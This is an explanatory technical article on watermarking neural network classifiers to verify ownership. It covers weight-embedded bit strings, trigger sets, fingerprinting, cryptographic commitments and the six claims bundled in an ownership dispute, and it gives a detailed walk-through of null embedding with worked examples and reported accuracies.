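# Neural network watermarking for ownership verification: how embedded marks are checked and what they prove

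## What a model watermark is and what an ownership claim contains

A neural network watermark is a secret pattern or behaviour that someone deliberately trains into a model to test for later in possible copies. Researchers adapted the technique from digital image, audio and video watermarking in 2017. A dispute over copying involves a claimant, who asserts ownership; a suspect model, which the claimant says is a copy of theirs; and a judge, who can be any neutral party that checks for the watermark.

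### Classifiers and why copies are hard to recognise

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network classifier's behaviour comes almost entirely from its weights, a very large set of numbers that the program combines with the input to compute the label. To train the network, the developer runs labelled examples through it, measures the error with a formula called a loss function, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. The developer then measures normal accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs, held back from training, that the model classifies correctly. Much of the work on watermarks uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as automobile, airplane and frog, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

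Training a good model takes data, expertise and sometimes weeks of computing, but the trained weights are a file that is easy to copy. An employee can leak the file, a customer can resell it, and anyone who obtains it can open a competing service.

Comparing files can catch an untouched copy of a model, but it stops working once the copy has been fine-tuned, or trained a little further, often on new data for a related task. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and honest users do it routinely because it takes far less computing than training from scratch. Pruning also changes the weights, since the developer sets the smallest ones to zero so that the model needs less computing to run. A thief can also change the file without any training. Many image classifiers contain layers of filters, which are small blocks of weights that the program slides across the picture. The order of the filters in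 a layer is arbitrary, so a thief can shuffle them and rearrange the next layer to match without changing any of the model's answers.

Comparing behaviour doesn't help much either. If two independent teams each train a classifier to 92% accuracy on the same ordinary test images, both classifiers must be right on at least 84% of them, so honest competitors' models should agree heavily. A watermark gives the owner something to look for that an honest competitor would have no reason to share. A network can hold a watermark because it usually has many more weights than its task needs. Many different settings of those weights perform about equally well, so the owner can steer training towards one that also carries a mark.

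### Writing a message into the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, did this steering with an extra term in the loss function. Their mark is a string of bits, b₁ to b_T, which the owner chooses. They took one layer of filters, averaged the weights across the filters (so that shuffling the filters makes no difference), and wrote the result as a single list of numbers w. The owner also draws a secret matrix X at random, with one row for each bit. To read bit j, one multiplies each number in w by the matching entry in row j and adds up the products:

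bit j = 1 if Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

In a toy example with three weights, w = (0.2, −0.1, 0.4), and a secret row (1, 2, −0.5), the weighted sum is 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.2. The sum is negative, so the bit is 0. If the owner wants a 1, training has to make the sum positive, for example by changing the weights to (0.25, −0.05, 0.28), which gives 0.01. A real layer has hundreds of weights, so the change can be spread across them and no single weight needs to move far.

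The nudging comes from the training formula, E(w) = E₀(w) + λR(w). E₀ is the ordinary loss for the classification task, λ sets how much the mark counts, and R is the penalty for misread bits:

R(w) = −Σⱼ (bⱼ log yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) log(1 − yⱼ)), where yⱼ = σ(Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ).

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The penalty is close to zero when the reading strongly matches the intended bit, and it grows when the reading differs from that bit. X stays fixed and only the weights change, which is the reverse of how this formula is normally used in machine learning.

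Uchida and colleagues embedded 256 bits in a layer with 576 averaged weights while training the network. Its test error on CIFAR-10 was 7.97%, against 8.04% for an unmarked network, so the mark did not measurably increase the error. When they added the bits to an already trained network without regard to its task, they could embed all of them only at a setting that raised the test error to 10.57%.

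The formula returns a string of bits from any network, marked or not. On the unmarked network, 53% of the bits were wrong, close to the 50% expected by chance. If the bits from unmarked weights behave like fair coin flips, the probability that all 256 match the message is 2⁻²⁵⁶. But this holds only if the claimant fixed X before seeing the suspect's weights. Someone who already has the weights can draw random rows, flip the signs in every row that gives the wrong bit, and so extract any message from someone else's model. The flipped rows look as random as honest ones, so no one can tell from the read-out alone whether X was fixed in advance. The cryptographic tools described below exist largely to deal with this problem.

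### Trigger sets

The other early approach puts the mark in the model's answers. The owner trains the model to reproduce chosen, usually wrong, labels for a collection of inputs called a trigger set. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) collected 100 abstract images and gave each a random label, such as "automobile" for a swirl of colour. They added two of these images to every batch of ordinary training images. The title refers to backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and sets off with a special input, because a trigger set is a backdoor that the owner installs.

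| Model | Normal accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Trigger labels reproduced, CIFAR-10 | Normal accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Trigger labels reproduced, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 93.42% | 7% | 74.01% | 1% |
| Marked while training from scratch | 93.81% | 100% | 73.67% | 100% |
| Marked after ordinary training | 93.65% | 100% | 73.62% | 100% |

Adi and colleagues took these measurements. The unmarked models do about as badly as random guessing, which would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, with its ten classes, and 1% of the time on CIFAR-100, with its hundred. Normal accuracy rises or falls by less than half a percentage point.

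Molloy, Zhang and colleagues at IBM (2018) tried three kinds of trigger in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*. A patent from the same team, *Protecting deep learning models using watermarking* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), illustrates them with cars and airplanes. In the first, the owner stamps the word "TEST" on photographs of cars and trains the model to label them as airplanes, while still labeling unstamped cars as cars. In the second, images of a handwritten 1, unrelated to the model's task, get the label "airplane". In the third, the owner adds a pattern of random noise to ordinary photographs. Normal accuracy again barely changed. *A survey of Deep Neural Network watermarking techniques* (Li, Wang and Barni, 2021) gives 78.6% for the unmarked CIFAR-10 model and between 78.12% and 78.49% for the three marked ones.

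An owner who uses a stamp instead of a list of memorised pictures won't run out of test inputs, because the stamp can be put on new photographs that the model has never processed. Null embedding, a method from 2019, also lays a pattern over ordinary inputs, but it trains the model to keep giving the correct label.

### What the judge needs access to

Reading bits out of the weights is called white-box verification, and it requires the judge to have the suspect model's weights. Checking a trigger set is called black-box verification, and it requires only the ability to send inputs and read outputs. Someone who has taken a model will probably run it behind an online service and publish nothing about its internals. The judge can then start a black-box check immediately by posing as an ordinary customer, but can't start a white-box check until somebody obtains the weights.

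White-box marks carry more information than trigger sets. A string of 256 bits can encode a name or a serial number, and Uchida and colleagues suggest giving each customer's copy its own string so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source. A trigger set normally yields only a count, which the judge compares with a threshold to reach a yes or no.

Both kinds of watermark depend on secrecy, because an opponent who learns the secret matrix, or sees the trigger images with their labels, can train the mark away. For the basic version of their scheme, Adi and colleagues therefore assume that the judge is honest and keeps the secret. They also describe more elaborate protocols for claimants who expect to prove ownership repeatedly in public.

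### Fingerprinting

An owner has to embed a watermark before the model is released or stolen. Fingerprinting can be done later because it changes nothing in the model. The owner looks for peculiarities that the finished model already has and checks whether the suspect model shares them. These peculiarities are often found with adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, carefully computed changes that make a model give a wrong answer. The owner searches for altered images that fool the original and its copies but not independent models, which others trained for the same task without using the original. The owner then sends these images to the suspect model and counts the matching answers, much as in a trigger-set check.

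Watermarking and fingerprinting provide similar evidence, but each has a drawback. Watermarking requires the owner to alter the model, although the chance of a coincidental match is easy to reason about because the owner picks arbitrary labels. Fingerprinting leaves the model unchanged but depends on finding behaviour that unrelated models don't share. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) makes the related criticism that designers of existing fingerprints use trial and error, without theory to guide them, to set how far the chosen inputs sit from the model's decision boundary, and that verification results can be inconsistent.

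The vocabulary is not settled in newer work on language models. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls fingerprinting "invasive" if it modifies the model and "intrinsic" if it doesn't. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (2026) uses the terms the same way, with "model watermarking" as a synonym for invasive fingerprinting. Here, "watermark" always means a mark that somebody trained into the model. Text watermarking marks the sentences a language model produces, so that people can recognise machine-written text. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) points out that this is a separate problem from showing that one model came from another.

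### Hashes, signatures and dated commitments

Whatever the method, the claimant holds a secret, called the key, that makes the test possible, either the matrix X with its message or the trigger images with their labels. Three standard cryptographic tools help establish facts about a key that the model's behaviour cannot establish.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, any change to the file gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same string. A hash is therefore very good at showing that two files are identical, but useless for recognising a copied model directly, because even the lightest fine-tuning changes the file.

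A digital signature uses a pair of linked numbers, one private and one public. Only the holder of the private number can produce a valid signature on a document, and anyone can check it with the public number. The check shows that a particular private number was used to sign the document, but identifying the person who holds that number requires a register or certificate.

A commitment lets a claimant fix a key now and reveal it later. The claimant combines the key with a random string, computes a short value from the two (a hash function can do this), and publishes only that value. The value reveals nothing about the key, a property called hiding. When the claimant later reveals the key and the random string, anyone can recompute the value to check them. The claimant cannot substitute a different key, a property called binding. If the claimant posts the value somewhere that records dates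 reliably, such as a public bulletin board or a blockchain, it becomes a timestamped commitment, which shows that the key existed on that date. Adi and colleagues recommend this so that nobody can make up a key after seeing a model. The sign-flipping trick with the secret matrix then fails against any model that appears after the date.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, put these parts together into a general description of an ownership claim. The claimant submits a trigger set, any extra information that the scheme requires, and a timestamped commitment that covers the claimant's identity, the claimant's model and the trigger set. The judge checks four things:

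- the claimant's own model reproduces the trigger labels often enough;
- the suspect model does so too;
- the commitment matches what the claimant has revealed;
- its date is earlier than that of any commitment from the other side.

Most proposals don't spell out the procedure this fully. Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 schemes and report that almost none explicitly mention timestamps and some omit commitments.

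### Six claims inside "this model is mine"

When the IBM method came out, Marc Stoecklin, a manager at the company, told a reporter that it was a way to "prove that someone has stolen a model", according to VentureBeat's *IBM's AI watermarking method protects models from theft and sabotage*. That is a lot to get out of some mislabelled pictures of cars. An accusation of theft bundles together at least six claims:

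1. The key matches the suspect model.
2. The match is not chance.
3. The key belongs to the claimant.
4. The key is older than any rival's.
5. The suspect model derives from the claimant's.
6. The claimant holds legal title to the model.

The test directly checks only one of these claims, that the key matches. The judge sends the model 100 triggers and counts how many receive their chosen labels.

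Whether the count could be luck depends on how unmarked models label the same inputs. With ten classes and randomly drawn labels, an unmarked model that in effect guesses should match about 10 out of 100, give or take 3 or so, and even 30 matches would be very hard to explain by luck. Gu and colleagues describe a single query as sufficient, but it gives a judge much less evidence. The risk of a false detection is never zero. As Li and colleagues explain in their survey, a designer can only estimate it and set the threshold to make it acceptably small, which means missing more real copies. The estimate also assumes that the labels are unrelated to how unmarked models behave, and a dishonest claimant has a strong incentive to violate that assumption.

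A key is only data, so anyone who obtains the trigger images can run the test and pass it. Li and Zhang (2019), in *How to Prove Your Model Belongs to You*, criticized earlier schemes for not clearly tying a model to its creator's identity. A claimant can establish that tie by signing the key or including a name in the commitment, provided they do so before anyone else has the key.

Priority matters because a thief can train a second mark into a stolen model and then accuse the owner of stealing it. Both keys match the model, neither match is due to chance, and each key belongs to the party presenting it. Registration dates, if they exist, can separate the two claims, but they show only when each party registered its key. An owner who trained first but never registered a key has no record to show.

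Most people who hear that a watermark "proves" copying take it to prove derivation. Liu and colleagues count a model as derived if it is an exact copy, a copy refined further, or a substitute trained on the original's answers, which is called model extraction. Their four checks are meant to pass only for derived models, on the premise that independent models fail the trigger test. Most of their paper shows how a dishonest claimant can get independent models to pass that test. A shared mark also leaves open which model, if either, was derived from the other. If two firms fine-tune the same marked open model, for example, the mark may turn up in both products although neither firm copied the other.

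Legal title is a different claim because it concerns rights rather than a file's history. Contracts, terms of employment and licences can affect it. In their patent, Gu and colleagues write that ownership is "not necessarily tantamount to a legal right" and may mean only provenance. Even a claimant with clear title might have granted the other side a licence.

An invented case shows how much the first claim and the last can differ. Ines, a freelance engineer, trains a model for a seed company to classify ten crop diseases. Her contract transfers all rights in the model to the company on delivery. Before delivering it, she trains 100 of her own triggers into it and posts a signed, timestamped commitment to them. Two years later the company puts the model online, and Ines accuses it of running her model.

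The judge sends the 100 triggers, and the online model returns the chosen label for 97 of them. Four classifiers from unrelated laboratories each return between 6 and 12 of the chosen labels. The commitment opens correctly, the signature is hers, and the company, which had never heard of watermarks, has no earlier record to challenge it with. Nobody disputes that the online model came from the file on her laptop. The first five claims are true, but the judge learns from the contract that the company bought the model, so the sixth is false.

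Different parties can hold the watermark key and the legal title to a model even when everyone acts in good faith. Uchida and colleagues expected that a platform distributing models might embed watermarks on behalf of the copyright holders. The platform would then be the party able to pass the verification test, even though it had never owned the models.

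## How null embedding puts a mark into a classifier

Li, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, designed null embedding to stop what they call piracy attacks, in which a thief trains a second mark into a stolen model to dispute its ownership. They wanted to tie the owner's mark so closely to the model's normal classification that adding another would ruin the model's accuracy.

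### Why older marks leave room for another

Anyone who holds a network's weights can train it further, and a little extra training can add a narrow new behaviour without disturbing the rest. Earlier watermark designs relied on this. Adi and colleagues, for example, marked a finished classifier by training it on 100 trigger images. A thief can add a second mark to a stolen copy in the same way with 100 images of their own, as Li and colleagues did in experiments described below. They attribute this weakness to the separation between the mark and the task. The label a model gives to an abstract image has no bearing on how it tells frogs from cars, so it can learn labels for more such images without disturbing its main task.

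*Effectiveness of Distillation Attack and Countermeasure on Neural Network Watermarking* (2019) supports the diagnosis with measurements taken during training. The network learned the most meaningful features of the real data first and memorised the noise images that carried the mark late in training. The paper concludes that such marks are "largely independent from the main classification task" and therefore easy to remove. It removes them by distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the old one's outputs. The same independence also helps an attacker add a rival mark, which is a different attack from removal.

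So Li and colleagues instead made the mark a condition that the model has to satisfy while it learns its ordinary task.

### The definition of null embedding

The owner starts with a pattern p, a grid the size of the input image in which every cell is white, black or grey. Most cells are grey. To apply the pattern to an image x, one overwrites each pixel under a white cell with a very large number λ and each pixel under a black cell with −λ, and leaves the pixels under grey cells alone. Li and colleagues write the result as x ⊕ [p, λ]. If F_θ(x) is the label that a classifier with weights θ gives to x, and y is the correct label, then the pattern is null-embedded when

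F_θ(x ⊕ [p, λ]) = F_θ(x) = y, for every image x.

The classifier must still label a picture of a frog as "frog" after the owner has overwritten part of the picture with values far outside the normal range. The embedding is "null" in the sense that the pattern has no effect on the label.

No real classifier fully meets this definition, because doing so would require labeling every possible image correctly. The practical measure is null-embedding accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly both with and without the pattern. The definition also lets λ grow without limit, but the working system fixes it at 2,000. Ordinary pixel values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, so a white cell is 2,000 times as bright as the brightest ordinary pixel. An ordinary image file can't store such a value, so the pattern has to be fed directly to the network as numbers, and a service that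 accepts only ordinary image files can't receive it.

Null embedding uses extreme pixel values because an ordinary patch would be too easy for a classifier to ignore. Most classifiers can recognise a frog with a small black square over one corner, even without being trained to. A pixel value of 2000 is much harder to ignore, because the first layer of a network multiplies pixel values by weights and adds up the products.

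Suppose that a pattern has only two coloured cells, white and then black, and that one unit in the first layer gives those pixels the weights −0.1 and 0.1. On an ordinary image the two pixels together contribute something between −0.1 and 0.1 to the unit's sum. With the pattern applied they contribute

(−0.1 × 2000) + (0.1 × −2000) = −400.

Many networks replace negative sums with zero, so this unit outputs zero and the others can still work normally. If the weights were 0.1 and −0.1 instead, the contribution would be +400, which could easily outweigh everything else the network computes. Training on patterned images pushes the weights away from the second pair and towards something like the first. A real network has many more units and may solve the problem differently, but a solution that works for one arrangement of white and black may not work for another.

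### True embedding and the inverted pattern

A model can pass a null-embedding test without having been trained on the owner's pattern. Li and colleagues found that checking null embedding alone could produce some false positives, and they suggest that one cause may be that some parts of a picture naturally have little influence on the classification. For example, if a corner is blank in almost every picture and the network's output doesn't depend on it, overwriting that corner may not change the classification.

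They therefore added a second behaviour, true embedding. It uses the inverted pattern, inv(p), in which white and black cells trade places and grey cells stay grey. Whatever the picture shows, the inverted pattern should produce one fixed label, y_W:

F_θ(x ⊕ [inv(p), λ]) = y_W, where y_W ≠ y.

The name "true embedding" is a little confusing, because the label is wrong for nearly every picture that receives it. True embedding is the same general kind of backdoor as IBM's "TEST" stamp, but it uses extreme pixel values instead of a visible word. A model that satisfies the formulas for both null and true embedding is "dual embedded".

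The toy unit shows why the two requirements needn't conflict, even though they involve the same pixels. With the inverted pattern, its two pixels contribute (−0.1 × −2000) + (0.1 × 2000) = +400. The unit that was inactive under the original pattern is now extremely active, and a later layer can use that activity to raise the score for y_W. On ordinary images the same two pixels contribute at most 0.1, so the connection does little harm.

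The null embedding half ties the mark to normal classification, which is supposed to make the mark resistant to piracy. The true embedding half adds a behavior that the judge can test for and that an unmarked model would not be expected to show.

In *Extending Null Embedding for Deep Neural Network (DNN) Watermarking*, Altınay, İşler and Erkin rebuilt the method independently in 2025 but left out its second half, true embedding. They considered null embedding reliable enough alone, and thought that adding true embedding complicated training and might reduce accuracy. However, their own measurements on handwritten digits, discussed below, are a good reason to keep true embedding.

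### From a signature to a mark

To tie the mark to a person, Li and colleagues derive all of it from a digital signature. The owner writes a short text v, made up of a unique identifier and a timestamp, and signs it with a private key to get a signature, sig. Four hash functions, all built on the standard function SHA-256, then turn sig into four large whole numbers. The parts of the mark are remainders after division, which is what "mod" means here. For an image of height H and width W, an n × n block of coloured cells and a classifier with Y labels:

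- fixed label: y_W = h₁(sig) mod Y
- white and black cells: bits = h₂(sig) mod 2^(n²)
- row of the block's top-left corner: h₃(sig) mod (H − n)
- column of that corner: h₄(sig) mod (W − n)

Every owner uses λ = 2000. The procedure is public and deterministic, so a judge who receives sig can recompute the mark and verify the signature with the owner's public key. Someone who copies the signature can't present it as their own, because it verifies only under the owner's public key.

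The timestamp in the signed text doesn't show when the text was signed, because the owner enters the date. To establish when the mark existed, the owner still needs a dated commitment held by someone else.

People normally publish signatures, but an owner has to keep this one private until a dispute, since anyone who sees it can compute the pattern. Li and colleagues suggest embedding several marks during the original training and revealing one at a time. They report that practical models can hold multiple independent marks without losing accuracy.

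Small changes to the recipe can weaken it. The version that Altınay and colleagues give uses one hash for everything, including the block's row and column. On a square image, both coordinates come from dividing that hash by the same number, so they are always equal and the block can only lie along the diagonal. That leaves 26 possible positions on a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 676 in the original recipe.

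### One mark on a 32 × 32 photograph

For example, a 6 × 6 block could be placed in a CIFAR-10 photograph of a frog, which is 32 pixels by 32. If the first hash, read as a whole number, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 10, the fixed label is "automobile", with the classes numbered from zero in the order airplane, automobile, bird and so on. If the third and fourth hashes leave remainders of 4 and 17 when divided by 26, the block covers rows 4 to 9 and columns 17 to 22, also counted from zero. The block is then near the top of the picture and right of centre.

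The second hash supplies 36 bits, with 1 for white and 0 for black. Say that they are, row by row:

100110, 010011, 111010, 001101, 100010, 011110.

The top row of the block therefore runs white, black, black, white, white, black. The whole block has 19 white cells and 17 black ones. The other 988 of the image's 1,024 pixels are grey in the pattern and keep their original values. The owner can now make three versions of the photograph.

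| Version of the frog photograph | What fills the 6 × 6 block | Label the marked model should give |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The photograph's own pixels, between 0 and 1 | Frog |
| Pattern applied | 2000 under the 19 white cells, −2000 under the 17 black cells | Frog |
| Inverted pattern applied | −2000 under those 19 cells, 2000 under those 17 | Automobile |

If the photograph showed a truck, the labels would be "truck", "truck" and "automobile". A picture of an automobile should get "automobile" all three times, which gives no information about true embedding, so the formula excludes such pictures by requiring y_W to differ from y.

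The number of possible marks follows from the recipe. There are 2³⁶ ways to colour the block, about 69 billion, along with 26 × 26 positions and 10 labels:

2³⁶ × 26 × 26 × 10 ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁴.

(A 6 × 6 block would actually fit in 27 × 27 places, but remainders after division by 26 stop at 25, so the last row and column of the image never carry a mark.)

If two owners sign different texts, the chance that they get the same mark by accident is about one in 460 trillion. That is ample protection against coincidence but weaker protection against deliberate forgery, because 4.6 × 10¹⁴ is only about 2⁴⁹, and cryptographers usually want a far larger number. A rival who has learned the owner's mark could keep signing new texts under their own name until one hashed to the same mark. At 10,000 attempts a second, this would take one machine about 1,500 years on average, and a thousand machines about 18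 months. Li and colleagues call forgery infeasible "under reasonable resource assumptions", which seems right for a lone thief but less certain for a large company fighting over a valuable model.

The count also treats two patterns that differ in a single cell as different marks, but only experiments can show whether a trained model responds to them differently.

### Training the mark in

The owner begins with an untrained network and minimises a loss with three terms:

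ℓ(x, y) + α · ℓ(x ⊕ [inv(p), λ], y_W) + β · ℓ(x ⊕ [p, λ], y).

Here ℓ(image, label) measures how badly the model does at assigning that label to that image. The first term covers the ordinary task, the second true embedding, and the third null embedding. The weights α and β set how much the two parts of the mark count relative to the ordinary task. If both are zero, training produces an unmarked classifier.

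A common choice for ℓ is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the wanted label. Imagine that, partway through training, the model gives the original frog a 90% probability of being a frog, the patterned frog 60%, and the inverted version a 20% probability of being an automobile. The three losses are 0.11, 0.51 and 1.61. With α = β = 0.1, the total is

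0.11 + (0.1 × 1.61) + (0.1 × 0.51) ≈ 0.32.

True embedding contributes more than half of that total, even with its small coefficient, so the next adjustment of the network's weights will mostly reduce the true embedding term. As the model gets better at producing "automobile" when triggered, that term shrinks and the ordinary task again accounts for most of each adjustment.

Li and colleagues call α and β injection rates, a name that fits how an owner can apply the formula without modifying the training software. The owner copies some of the training images, applies the pattern to the copies, and adds them to the training set with the appropriate labels. The injection ratio is the number of marked copies divided by the number of original images. In their reimplementation, Altınay and colleagues kept all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and added null-embedded copies of a random 10% of them,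 so the network trained on 55,000 images. Each marked image counts as much as an original, but there are only a tenth as many, so the effect on the total is about the same as setting β to 0.1.

There isn't much evidence on how high the ratio should be. *Extending Null Embedding for Deep Neural Network (DNN) Watermarking* (Altınay, 2024), the bachelor's thesis behind the later paper, notes that the original experiments used a 50% ratio for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The thesis found that the 50% ratio improved neither normal accuracy nor detection of the mark, and used 10% throughout.

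### Why the mark has to go in at the start

Li and colleagues' design aims to stop anyone from adding another null embedding after the owner's. The owner must therefore mark the model during its initial training, because if an owner could easily add a null embedding to a finished model, a thief could easily add another to the stolen copy.

The paper gives a geometrical explanation for why it is hard to add a second pattern to a trained model. Every possible setting of the network's weights is a point on a landscape whose height is the loss, and training moves downhill. Requiring the model to classify correctly despite the pattern p rules out much of this landscape. The paper says this "projects" the optimisation space into a smaller area, where training has to find a good classifier. A different pattern defines a different area, so a thief who wants to add one must move the finished model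 out of the area where it learned to classify. The model then has to unlearn its old rules before it can learn new ones.

Li and colleagues present this account as a hypothesis supported by experiments. They have no theorem for how large these areas are or how far apart they lie. They test two predictions. The first is that a small pattern leaves enough room for an accurate classifier. On digits, faces, traffic signs and CIFAR-10 objects, they found that a pattern could cover up to 10% of the input without noticeable harm, although they also report losses of 0.1% to 1.5% for a 6 × 6 block on a 28 × 28 image. The second is that adding another pattern later will break the model, which it did. On the digit task, a thief with all the training data needed about ten times as much training to embed a new pattern and repair the damage as to train a fresh model with that pattern.

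The experiments show more clearly that the model breaks than why it breaks. They also show that a model can hold several marks if all of them are embedded at the start, which complicates any explanation. The areas for different patterns must therefore overlap, and the overlap must contain a good classifier. Since two patterns can be compatible, whatever stops the thief must arise in moving from one trained model to another.

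A more mundane explanation is that the extreme values themselves ruin the model. When Altınay and colleagues tested unmarked CIFAR-10 models on patterned images, the average loss was about 74, against 0.85 on ordinary ones. Losses that large can produce very large weight updates, and a few of these might ruin a finished model whatever the shape of the landscape. If so, the protection might depend on how carefully the thief trains. A thief could, for example, start with a small λ and raise it gradually. A theorem about the landscape would rule out this workaround if it applied to every training method, but failed attacks are evidence only about the methods tried.

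### What the owner pays

The most immediate drawback is longer training time. Altınay estimates that enlarging the training set by 10% for null embedding makes training take about 10% longer, and remarks that this may be too much for a business. If the owner also adds true-embedded copies of another 5% of the images, training should take about 15% longer in total. This adds a few minutes or hours for a small classifier, but several days for a model that takes a month to train on a large cluster.

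Li and colleagues acknowledge that an owner must choose the mark before training and can change it only by training again from scratch. If the signature leaks, the owner has to retrain the model or rely on any spare marks embedded at the start. If the owner sells the model, it still carries the seller's mark and resists the buyer's. In the invented case of the crop-disease classifier, the seed company would have owned the model but would have had to pay for a new training run to replace the freelancer's mark with its own.

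Because of the same restriction, giving each customer's copy its own mark, as Uchida and colleagues suggested, would take a separate training run for each copy, which is impractical. Null embedding also can't protect a model that a company has already trained, or one that a developer makes by fine-tuning somebody else's trained network.

It is also unclear how well the method scales. Li and colleagues lacked the computing power to test it on models for ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs used for larger classifiers. The small images in their tests limited the blocks to 36 cells. They expect that ImageNet's larger images could take a 24 × 24 block (576 cells), which would vastly increase the number of possible patterns. Altınay tested only on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, using a laptop-class workstation, and calls both datasets fairly simple.

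Li and colleagues left audio and text for future work. Audio is a list of numbers, so one could conceivably overwrite a few samples with ±2000. Text is harder because a language model reads items from a fixed vocabulary, which has no equivalent of an extreme numerical value.

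## How the owner checks the mark: normal, null-embedding and true-embedding accuracy

To check for a null-embedded mark, the judge runs each test input through the suspect model three times: unaltered, with the owner's pattern, and with the inverted pattern. *Persistent and Unforgeable Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Willson and colleagues, 2019) described an early version of the method. The 2020 revision describes the full check and reports results on six tasks.

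### The judge's procedure

The claimant gives the judge a signature, a public key and the text that the owner signed. The judge then takes these steps:

1. Use the public key to check that the signature is valid for the text. If it isn't, the claim fails before anyone has queried the model.
2. Put the signature through the public hashing recipe to regenerate the pattern p, its inverse inv(p) and the fixed label y_W.
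3. Gather test inputs with known correct labels, and record the suspect model's answer to each of them in all three forms.
4. Calculate null-embedding accuracy, φ_null, and true-embedding accuracy, φ_true.
5. Pass the claim only if the smaller of the two exceeds a threshold, which Li and colleagues set at 80%.

The two accuracies are

φ_null = Pr(F_θ(x ⊕ [p, λ]) = F_θ(x) = y)

φ_true = Pr(F_θ(x ⊕ [inv(p), λ]) = y_W),

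where Pr stands for the share of test inputs that meet the condition in brackets. The judge also learns the model's normal accuracy, Pr(F_θ(x) = y), at no extra cost, because φ_null already requires the answers to the unaltered inputs. The pass rule doesn't use it.

Take 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and a marked model that performs exactly at the average Li and colleagues report. It labels 856 of the unaltered photographs correctly. With the pattern applied, 841 of those 856 keep their correct labels. With the inverted pattern, all 1,000 come back as "automobile", if that is the fixed label. The two accuracies are 84.1% and 100%, the smaller is above 80%, and the claim passes. (About 100 of the photographs really do show automobiles, so even an accurate model that ignored the block would score about 10% on true embedding.)

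Because the judge regenerates the mark from the signature, a claimant can't submit just any pattern that the suspect model responds to. This protection depends on the number of possible marks. One of the six tasks classifies short accelerometer recordings, and its inputs are so small that Li and colleagues used a 3 × 3 block, as wide as the input. Their method then allows 2⁹ colourings, 77 positions and 6 labels, or about 240,000 marks. A rival who knew the owner's mark and tried 10,000 signatures a second could find one that produced the same mark in about 24 seconds on average.

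Li and colleagues ran the check in less than five seconds per model on a single machine with a graphics card, using their full test sets of 988 to 12,630 inputs. Using 1,000 inputs took about one second and gave nearly the same result on CIFAR-10, 84.6% compared with 84.1% for the full set. The judge can choose the inputs, which removes any suspicion that the claimant picked favourable ones.

### Results on marked models

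For each task, Li and colleagues trained ten unmarked models and ten marked ones, each with its own random mark. The table shows the average for each group as percentages.

| Task | Classes | Normal accuracy, unmarked | Normal accuracy, marked | Null-embedding accuracy | True-embedding accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 98.7 | 98.4 | 96.8 | 100 |
| Faces (YouTube Faces) | 1,283 | 99.1 | 97.8 | 97.7 | 100 |
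| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 96.4 | 96.1 | 95.9 | 100 |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 87.6 | 85.6 | 84.1 | 100 |
| Spoken digits (SSCD) | 10 | 97.6 | 97.9 | 97.7 | 100 |
| Physical activity (WISDM) | 6 | 87.2 | 87.7 | 87.2 | 100 |

All the marked models passed. True embedding worked on every test input, and none of these inputs had appeared in training, so the models had learned to respond to the inverted pattern itself rather than to particular pictures containing it.

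Li and colleagues describe the effect on normal accuracy as minor, and the average loss is about half a percentage point. But marked CIFAR-10 models lost two points, well outside the variation between training runs. Although the face models lost only 1.3 points, their error rate rose from 0.9% to 2.2%, so they misidentified more than twice as many pictures. That could matter a great deal to a customer buying a face recogniser.

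These are all fairly small networks, with two to six convolutional layers. In *Piracy-Resistant DNN Watermarking by Block-Wise Image Transformation with Secret Key*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2021) point out that nobody had yet confirmed null embedding on the larger residual networks common in image classification.

### The ceiling on null-embedding accuracy

Li and colleagues observe that null-embedding accuracy "depends heavily" on normal accuracy. The definition implies something stronger. An input counts towards φ_null only if the model labels it correctly both with and without the pattern. Every such input also counts towards normal accuracy, so

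φ_null ≤ normal accuracy.

In the example of 1,000 photographs, the judge looks for survivors among the 856 that the model got right. If the pattern somehow led the model to correct one of its other 144 answers, that photograph still wouldn't count. One can write the relation as

φ_null = normal accuracy × s,

where s is the survival rate, the share of correct answers that stay correct once the pattern is in place.

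This ceiling helps catch mistakes. A table in the paper's appendix appears to have its null and true headings swapped. As printed, it gives the CIFAR-10 models a null-embedding accuracy of 100%, which is impossible for a model with a normal accuracy of 85.6%.

Comparing a reported verification accuracy with normal accuracy can also show when two studies have measured different things. Altınay and colleagues report a "verification accuracy" of 96.67% for square patterns on CIFAR-10, but a normal accuracy of only 82.44% on images held back from training. The verification figure can't be null-embedding accuracy on the held-back images. It is much closer to the 98.41% their models scored on the training images, so they probably applied the pattern to training images, which the network had largely memorised. They recommend a threshold of 90% for CIFAR-10 and 99% for digits. Under Li and colleagues'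 definition, the average marked model would fall below both thresholds.

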